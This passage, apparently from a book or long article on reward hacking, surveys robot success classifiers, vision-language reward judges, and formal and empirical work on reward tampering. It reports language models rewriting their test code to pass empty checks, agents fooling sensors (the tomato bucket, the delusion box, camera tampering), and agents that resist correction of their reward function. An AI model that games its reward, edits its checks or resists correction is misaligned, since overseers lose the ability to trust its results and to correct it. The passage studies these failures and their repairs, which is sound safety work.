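4. The robot trains on the updated reward, and the cycle returns to step 2.

If the robot finds a strange pose that the classifier mistakes for success, that pose becomes a negative example in the next round, and the reward for it falls.

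One worry is that a robot that begins to succeed will have its real successes counted as failures. The form of the classifier is meant to deal with this:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)).

D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the person's examples, π(a | s) is the probability that the robot's policy chooses action a in state s, and the reward comes from the term p. When the robot often repeats a successful action, π rises and D falls, so p can stay high.

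With VICE, the ant finished about 0.6 metres from its target. But the method needed 500 examples of success for the ant, and 10,000 for an arm that used camera images to push an object. It also needed millions of steps of experience, which is impractical on a physical robot.

Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to reuse old experience, and added occasional questions to a person. At fixed intervals, the program picks the recent image with the highest estimated probability of success and asks whether the task is really done. Asking about the images that the classifier was least sure of worked less well, because a robot exploits confident mistakes. They tested the result on a real arm, with 80 example pictures and 25 to 75 questions per task:

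| Task | Plain classifier | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. More questions wouldn't help if a hand in front of an object produces the same image as a real grasp, because a person who sees only that image can't tell whether the object has been grasped.

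### Vision-language models as judges

A *vision-language model* takes images and text, so one model can judge many tasks from their written instructions. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 ways of building robot rewards from these and related models. Different designs estimate whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how much time remains, or how much reward is still to come. Others combine several of these outputs.

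These judges can make mistakes that a person would catch easily. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. It also gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same recording.

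Policies do learn to exploit such errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained to fit a nut using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, most failures combined high rewards with little real success. When the specialised model SOLE-R1 supplied it, failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

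A simple precaution is to reward an attempt only when the detector assigns a high probability to success. In 2018, Xie and colleagues gave no reward below a chosen probability, and *VLAW* (2026) does much the same with a vision-language model. When asked directly whether an attempt had succeeded, the model answered "yes" too often. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced the false positives. A threshold can also reject real successes, and it does not catch failures that the detector rates as very likely successes.

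Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. They counted a failed attempt as *false credit* if the judge's final score for it reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. They measured this on motions that had no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper, and on actions that broke the instruction, such as using the wrong object. Three judges, VLAC-Cut, TOPReward and VLAC-8B, gave false credit to at least half of these failures. GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora-Rewarder and Robometer gave it to few.

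None of the 27 judges could report that the camera view was inadequate. When the view showed nothing of the task, most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress. A common accuracy test does not reveal this, because it checks only whether scores rise over time in recordings of successful attempts. A control that used only the elapsed time scored perfectly on it.

### Opening the wrong drawer

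Robometer did well on false credit, but a robot can still learn the wrong thing from it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

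They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (the initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer was little better than chance at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, scoring the success higher only 54% of the time. Its overall accuracy looked fine. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time, because most failures barely moved a drawer and were easy to reject. Judging by the success rate alone, the training also seemed to be working.

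Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose that training maximises reward but penalises departures from the initial policy π₀, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy then produces a trajectory τ with probability

π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β}.

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average across everything the initial policy does. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes scored well above average, so both became more common, while attempts that did little became rarer. A reward model can therefore score success higher than opening the wrong drawer, and training on it can still make the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

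Developers can therefore test for this problem before training by labeling a few hundred attempts by the initial policy, scoring them, and checking whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they had made seven of the predictions in advance. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a similar decoy. Training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement that the test had flagged, and eliminated them when the cubes' positions were swapped.

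In their repair, a program copies the simulated scene after each attempt, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and has Robometer score images of the copy. Opening the upper drawer now earns little reward, because those images show it in its original position. In the flagged stacking arrangement, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Simply cancelling the reward whenever another object moved did not work for the drawers, because successful attempts also nudged neighbouring drawers. The repair requires training in a simulator, and the program has to know which objects the instruction names.

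## An agent that can rewrite its own reward function

Robots that trained on Robometer's scores could exploit its mistakes, but they couldn't change Robometer itself. An agent with access to the program that computes its reward can also edit that program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this *reward-function tampering* in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function.

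An older and looser name for this is *wireheading*. The name alludes to experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and kept pressing it until they forgot to eat and sleep. A software agent could do something similar. Some copies of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable enough agent could set the score directly instead of playing the game.

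### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. Two squares of the grid hold the numbers that define the reward, θ_diamond and θ_rock, and at each step t the agent receives

R_t = θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

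The numbers for diamonds and rocks are each either +1 or −1, and each flips when the agent steps on its square. The designer intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the two start out reversed. If the agent crosses the square where a user stands, the user corrects both numbers.

The grid contains two rocks and one diamond. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that under every plan the objects sit in the goal area for the last ten steps, and ignore the earlier steps.

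| Plan | Delivered | Reward received | Score by the initial reward function | Score by the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, leave the numbers alone | 2 rocks | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Visit the user | 1 diamond | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Avoid the user, flip θ_diamond | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 30 | 10 | −10 |

An agent that predicts its future reward and picks the largest total will flip the number, because then everything it delivers earns a point. An agent won't flip it if it predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function. That function counts the diamond against the score, so a later self that delivered the diamond would lower the score from 20 to 10.

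The second agent is no use to the designer, though, because it has preserved a reward function that was wrong from the start. It delivers two rocks and no diamond, which is a worse result than the tampering agent's.

### The path through the reward function

A *causal influence diagram* can show whether the incentive is possible. It shows an agent's decisions as squares, the quantities it maximises as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows stand for causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish one, since an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

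Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state that follows, Θ₂ the pair of numbers after that action, and R₂ the next reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the upper path, by moving objects. Tampering uses the lower one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem while designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, and proposed a remedy in 2007. Everitt and colleagues call it *current-reward-function optimisation*. At time k, the agent stops maximising

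Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

and maximises

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

instead. The change is one subscript. Future states now get their scores from the reward function in force at the moment of choosing, so the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ disappears.

A longer path survives:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent's reward function tomorrow will affect what it does tomorrow, which affects the states that today's function scores. What the agent does next depends on whether it accounts for this when it plans.

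### Whether the agent accepts correction

Suppose the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function. It predicts that visiting the user would lead it to deliver the diamond and no rocks, which scores −10 by that function. So it avoids the user and delivers rocks. Such an agent protects its reward function from the designer's changes as well as from accidental ones.

The alternative is an agent that plans as if it will keep pursuing its present goal even if the numbers change. It takes the shortest route to the rocks, which crosses the user's square, because it expects to deliver rocks whether or not it avoids that square. The user corrects the numbers, and from then on the agent collects diamonds. The diagram for this design has no path from Θ₂ to any reward that the agent considers.

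This agent can work against itself, carrying rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Its indifference also applies to harmful changes. If the shortest route crossed the square that holds θ_diamond, it would take that route and flip the number. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two designs to the designer, who has to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than being able to make changes.

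The designer may make that choice without noticing. Some variants of SARSA, a learning algorithm that bases its estimates on the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally produce agents that anticipate changes to their goal. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may produce agents that ignore such changes.

Both results rest on assumptions that could fail in practice. One is that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other parties can inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The result for the agent that anticipates changes also assumes that the reward function gives no information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might edit the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

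### Looking the function up once

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference between the two kinds of agent with a box that issues rewards. The first agent's task is to get high output from the box. Even if the box is intelligent and punishes interference, this agent has a reason to seize control of it, and will find a way if it is clever enough. The second agent runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box before acting, so the current box scores the plan to hack it and gives that plan a low score.

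In Abram Demski's terms, one agent maximises whatever function is in its utility module, and the other maximises that function. If a is the address of the module, the first agent's goal is

Σ_t Bind(a, s_t)(s_t),

which resolves the pointer afresh in every future state. The second agent resolves it once, f = Bind(a, s_now), and maximises

Σ_t f(s_t).

Only the first goal can be met by changing what is stored at a. Demski calls this the *easy problem of wireheading*, because a design that avoids it is known. (The hard problem is an agent that works on the people who supply its feedback.)

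Demski and Garrabrant trace the safer design to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey and use his name for it, an *observation-utility maximiser*. This agent applies its own utility function U to its whole history of observations and actions, rather than adding up rewards that arrive from outside. Demski and Garrabrant remark that one can try many ways to stop an advanced reinforcement learner from wireheading and see it work against each one, but that the problem vanishes on switching to this design.

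Somebody still has to supply U. Dewey's proposal was to let the agent be unsure which utility function is right and learn from experience. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h),

where h is a possible history and P(U | h) is how probable each utility function would be in the light of it. A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that can bring its owner a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose that the drone thinks the owner is 70% likely to want it at work. Flying straight there has an expected utility of 0.7, if a correct delivery is worth 1. Checking for a message first brings this close to 1, so the drone has a reason to find out what the owner wants.

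There is a catch in P(U | h), because the agent's own actions are part of h. A drone with a careless rule for weighing evidence might send itself a message in favour of the nearer address. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for learning processes that are *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function an agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. They describe two:

- A *direct learner* treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's messages as evidence about it.
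- A *counterfactual* agent works out which reward function it would have had if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that one.

The direct learner and the counterfactual agent both collect diamonds in the grid, and unlike the indifferent agent, they can plan ahead for a correction. But they have an incentive to gather information about the user's wishes, possibly by forceful interrogation. The direct learner also depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how the user's messages relate to the user's wishes, and if those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

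### Three agents and a chess program

Much of this rests on an older formal result by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016). In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, they consider an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They ask which kinds of agent would use the bug.

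A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. If γ is the discount on later steps, the constant function is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

and no policy can do better. With γ = 0.9 that is 10, while honest play averaging 0.5 per step would be worth 5. The agent makes the change, and in the worst case cares afterwards only about surviving so that nobody changes it back.

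An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current reward function but assumes it will keep acting as it does now. It therefore ignores how self-modification would change its behavior, so it may or may not use the bug and could wreck itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent also judges outcomes by its present utility function, but it predicts how its modified self would behave. It sees that a self with a constant utility function would have no reason to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. Self-modification is therefore harmless even if the agent can make any change at any time, provided that it knows what the change will do and judges the consequences by its current goal.

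"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original utility function. If that function is wrong, the agent will resist having it fixed. The agent may also switch off its own learning or exploration if they lower its expected score. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program that reports the result.

The ignorant agent has much the same design as the agent in the grid that lets the user correct it. Its indifference looked like a defect in 2016, because the agent might damage itself, but by 2021 it was seen as an advantage, because the agent doesn't resist its designer.

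### Turner's objection

All these agents explicitly calculate the value of future states or rewards, but a network trained by reinforcement learning may not. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people had confused the signal that trains a network with the network's goal. In the usual training methods, reward follows the network's action and strengthens whatever computations led to it.

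In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. When the robot later finds out about the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because nothing in its training has strengthened button-pressing. If it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is, its existing goal gives it a reason not to press it. The realistic chess agent reasons the same way, but nobody designed the robot to do so.

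Turner acknowledged that the argument mainly applies to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. An exception is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. It would take control of its reward. Critics objected that developers want powerful systems to plan over long periods, so the exceptions may be the cases that matter.

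Demski agreed that reinforcement learners don't pursue reward by definition, but gave a different reason to worry. Suppose one robot aims to put rubbish in a bin, and another aims at whatever triggers the reward, in this case a button. While the button is out of reach, the two robots behave alike and receive the same reward. If it comes within reach during training, the second robot receives more. No feedback can favour the first robot over the second, because the second is aiming at the feedback itself.

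Turner answered that timing might favour the intended goal over a rival, even if the rewards can't. If the robot learns to care about rubbish before it knows it is being trained, and already earns nearly all the available reward, little reward is left to strengthen a rival goal. Demski doubted, with low confidence, that the order of experience matters that much in deep networks.

The two arguments are mostly compatible. Demski's shows that reward can't remove a reward-seeking goal once it is there, but not that one will form. That depends a lot on how easily a network can learn to aim at its reward. Ease of learning also mattered in CoinRun, where the reward couldn't rule out the wrong goal either.

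For the robot, the answer may be "not easily", since it starts with no information about rewards. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it. Turner conceded this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't think ordinary training will produce it spontaneously.

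*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests another route, in which an AI that had no chance to tamper during training might later come to see its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism, and behave very differently once it can reach that mechanism. It compares this AI to a bear cub that behaves well for fish and grows into a grizzly that understands its own strength. But the analogy assumes that the cub was working for the fish all along, which Turner disputes.

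### Language models with access to their reward code

In the first well-known experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to game, then placed them where they could edit their own reward function. Some models edited it, although they had not been trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that this happened in under 1% of trials, and that neither retraining the models not to game their tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review also cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

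Turner takes the low rate as support, because the models almost always left the reward function alone even though it was plainly broken and the training pushed them towards tampering. That seems a fair reading of how often they tampered, but it doesn't explain why the tampering outlasted attempts to remove it.

In Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), tampering became the dominant behavior. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models were allowed to rewrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt encouraged them to do so.

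From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in many of their attempts. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. After about 10 steps the models went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with code that checked nothing, and this soon became their main approach. The same three phases appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

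Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because solving problems honestly brought too little reward. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting its reward function, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did go back. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. Rewriting became the dominant behavior sooner when the limit was lower.

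This supports Demski's point about feedback, since full marks for an empty test strengthened the habit of writing empty tests, and nothing in the reward discouraged it. It also fits Turner's account of how reward works, because the models were already trying to rewrite the tests at the start, so the reward had a behavior to strengthen. The experiment can't show whether either model came to aim at reward for its own sake. They could solve few of the harder problems, so they seldom had to choose between finishing a task and getting the reward.

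Turner has specified a test that would separate the two. After ordinary training, a system would have to choose getting more reward over completing the task when it could not do both, more than 70% of the time and across varied kinds of task. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal. Wu and Tang's models interfered with the signal, but on only one kind of task.

A model may also have a motive between seeking reward and doing the task as intended. One reader of Turner's essay suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, but that "solve" here means something closer to getting a good score than to doing what the user meant, and can include altering the test code. Another reader asked whether the distinction matters, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that it changes what developers should work on. If a model does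 aim at reward, securing the reward function becomes more important, and a model that keeps learning after release may still have a reward signal it could overwrite.

Wu and Tang also used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to extract a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to taking a shortcut. Attempts that rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction than other attempts 97% of the time. Comparable directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the rewriting less closely.

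Their repair uses this score during training. The training method compares several attempts at one problem and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. Wu and Tang first reduce the reward r of any attempt whose shortcut score is above average. In one version,

r′ = r − α max(z, 0),

where z is the attempt's standardised shortcut score and α, set to 2, controls the size of the penalty. This suppressed rewriting more reliably than filtering the shortcut direction out while the model was writing. They add that when the only problem is write access to the tests, it is generally simpler to take the access away.

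## Rewards computed from sensors

Taking away write access to the tests protects the reward function, but the function also needs information about the world, usually from sensors. An agent that interferes with the sensors can raise its reward without changing the function.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep returning to them. Its reward at each step is the number of tomatoes that look watered. When the agent steps onto a square that holds a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every tomato looks watered, though the plants keep drying out.

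Leike and colleagues also kept a score that the agent never received, based on how many tomatoes were actually watered. They trained two standard reinforcement learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket, which earned them a lot of reward but a poor hidden score.

Leike and colleagues note that this test might seem unfair, because in the agent's data the bucket looks just like a sprinkler that waters the whole garden at once. In either case, the agent steps on a square and all the tomatoes turn wet. They point to *decoupled* reinforcement learning as a partial answer, in which an agent can learn the reward for one state while it is in another. For example, a person standing outside the bucket might give the agent a report on the bucket square. With several sources, the agent has a chance of noticing that one of them is corrupt.

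### Why protecting the reward function doesn't help

Everitt and colleagues treat this as the other half of reward tampering. Let S_t be the state of the world, C_t the condition of the sensors, O_t the resulting observation and Θ_t the numbers that define the reward function. Then

O_t = O(S_t; C_t) and R_t = R(O_t; Θ_t).

An agent can raise R_t by changing S_t, which is the intended way, or by changing Θ_t or C_t. The bucket changes C_t, along the path

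A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂.

Scoring future outcomes with the present reward function is the remedy for a rewritable reward function, but it doesn't remove the incentive to use the bucket. The present function counts tomatoes that look wet, and the agent's observations from under the bucket will be full of them.

It is harder to freeze the sensors in the same way, so that the agent scores future states as today's camera would show them. A reward function is a program that accepts any string of bits, so the agent can run it on any observation it predicts. But the relation between the world and the camera's picture takes a state of the world as its input, so the agent would first need an internal representation of that state.

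A definition of tampering has to exclude ordinary actions that change an agent's observations, such as turning its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as changing the relation between the observations and the features that matter to the task, beyond the range that the designer intended. An agent that sticks a photograph of wet tomatoes in front of its camera is tampering by this definition, because the camera's image no longer depends on the real tomatoes, even though it still accurately shows what is in front of the camera.

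They illustrate this with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent can see only four squares. The reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a special square, the agent can tape a small picture of a diamond over part of its lens, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. The grid has one real diamond, but the plan with the highest reward is to cover the whole view with fake ones and then go to the goal area.

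Taping the lens also blinds the agent, which may need its sight to act. This gives it some reason to leave the camera alone, but only if the agent and the reward function use the same camera. If the designer gives the reward function a separate camera, the agent can tamper with that one and still see where it is going.

A reward function could instead receive the whole history of actions and observations, including the trip to the special square. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, then some function of the history rewards only that way of acting. In the grid, that function would reward the agent for taking one step up and one step right, and then stopping. But a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly. The hard part is writing a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it.

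### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) had already asked which kinds of agent would cheat in this way. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it. As part of each action, the agent gives the box a small program d. When the world produces an observation o′, the agent receives d(o′).

Consider an agent that maximises a reward of at most 1 per step. Let P be its estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Setting the reward to 1 is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), if we generously assume that honest behaviour would earn the full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

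P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent has to be about 67% sure that a delusion box exists before it switches from honest work to the box, and if honest work earns 0.9, about 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work only delays the switch, because an agent that explores a world with a delusion box can become almost certain that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose goal is a built-in function of its observations. It receives no reward from outside, and nothing can edit its goal. This agent also uses the box, programming it to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. They add that the self-rewriting program for which Schmidhuber designed his protection would not avoid the box either. An agent that aims to predict its observations correctly uses the box to make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks new knowledge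 avoids the box most of the time, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

The reward-seeking agent stays active when it uses the box. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user, but one who can still reason and receive information about the world, since it only has to falsify the reward. If something in the world could change the agent's code, its reward would no longer be guaranteed. They argue that the agent would then do best by behaving like one whose only goal is to survive. They show this only for a simplified case, and offer most of their results as arguments, not full proofs.

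### Language models in the tomato garden

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 gridworlds to text and tried them on four language models, without training the models on them. At each step a model received the grid as characters, along with its last few observations and moves, and chose where to go next. These are the average scores in the tomato garden:

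| Model | Observed reward (tomatoes that look watered) | Hidden reward (tomatoes that are watered) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observations. But they told each model only that it was the letter A in a gridworld and could move in four directions. They left the objective and any mention of watering or rewards out of the prompts, partly so that the models would not recognise a familiar safety test.

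This limits what the scores can show. The gap for GPT-5-mini means that it spent time on the bucket square, where it would have collected unearned reward, but not that it went there for the reward, since it had no way of knowing there was one. Likewise, the lack of a gap for Qwen3-235B-Instruct shows that it stayed off the square, not that it was declining to cheat. In another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score for not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an item to collect.

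They tested the effect of stating the goal only in a boat race, where an agent can cheat by moving back and forth over one square instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so much of its failure came from not knowing the task, although Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told. An instruction to keep the tomatoes watered might have made a similar difference.

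Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models on the observed reward. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. They had shown no such gap before training, so training on the observed reward did produce the cheating. The training experiments did not include the tomato garden, so they did not test whether a language model would learn to use the bucket for reward.

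### Scoring the world-model instead of the picture

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed building agents that, like people, judge the state of the world from an internal model rather than directly from what they sense. He gives the example of caring about pet dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. He judges how happy they are from a mental model of the house, and watching a film doesn't change that model because he knows that films are make-believe.

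The agent first uses its history h of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment,

q = argmax P(h | q) ρ(q),

where ρ(q) is how plausible the model was beforehand, with shorter models counting as more plausible. The model contains hidden variables. Let z be one possible history of their values. The agent's utility is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

which averages the utility of each possible hidden history, weighted by how probable that history is given everything the agent has seen and done.

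Suppose an agent's utility at each step is 1 if its only tomato plant is wet and 0 if it is dry. The agent waters the plant, then steps under the bucket, which makes the plant look wet in the picture. A reward based on the picture stays at 1 for as long as the agent stands there. But an accurate model includes the bucket's effect on the picture and the plant's 3% chance of drying at each step. The probability that the plant is still wet after n steps is 0.97ⁿ, so the agent's expected utility is about 0.5 after 23 steps and 0.22 after 50. The agent does better by leaving the bucket and watering the plant.

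Such an agent also has a reason to keep its sensors working. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent predicts a variable that keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. By watching the variable, the agent can get three of every four predictions right and guess the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overrides its sensor, it guesses every time and averages 0.5. This incentive depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would not need to keep observing it. Hibbard argued from two small examples and did not prove the result for agents in general.

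The repair works only if the agent's model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts this but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be killed while drying their hair.

The method also depends on finding the right variable in the agent's model. The agent learns this model, so the designer can't know what it will contain, and the utility function has to start as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", perhaps with photographs and an address to help identify him. If σ is the specification, the agent has to compute Bind(σ, q), the part of the model that σ refers to. There may be no such part, or several candidates, and the match can change as the agent learns more. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can do the matching.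 Matching is easy in the two examples because their models have only a few variables and a phrase like "the variable that is not observed" picks out exactly one.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that two models can store the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If training replaced one model with the other, a reward function that used these numbers would start to encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to stop its model from being updated. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no incentive to do so, but its reward function still has to interpret the model correctly, or the agent can exploit the errors.

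The model may also fail to track the real tomatoes. Training it to predict observations pushes it to represent them only if some possible future observation would reveal their condition. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that a utility function of the hidden state alone gives an agent no incentive to delude itself. But an agent that is still learning which utility function is correct may shift the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy.

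### The diamond and the picture of the diamond

Hibbard's repair therefore requires someone to find where a machine's learned model represents "the tomato is wet". Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a diamond in a guarded vault.

An AI system controls the vault's locks, sensors and other devices. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate how good some of the predicted videos look, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted video that model rates highest. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can look just as good in the predicted video as one that stops a thief.

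More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a more capable system may find plans that fool them all. Depending on cameras would also mean buying more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

Their alternative relies on the fact that the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show once it stops showing the room. This is *latent knowledge* because it affects the predictions but does not appear in the video. They want to add a *reporter* that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

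At least two different reporters would pass that training. Let z be everything that the predictor has inferred about the situation, v the video and p the plan. A *direct translator* answers from

T(z),

where T converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every position (x, y, z) in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". T finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which human category that position belongs to. A *human simulator* answers from

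H(v, p),

which is what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it on camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after a clumsy attempt to fool the camera, which any viewer would notice | No | No |
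| A thief takes it after tampering that no viewer would notice | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first three rows, because people can't reliably label the last one. If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters get the same score, and something other than the data determines which one training produces. CoinRun had the same problem when the coin was always at the end of the level. Here the labels may even favour the human simulator, because they come from people watching videos. Whenever a person makes a mistake, the human simulator matches the label and the direct translator does not. If training produces the human simulator, the system can again choose plans that fool people.

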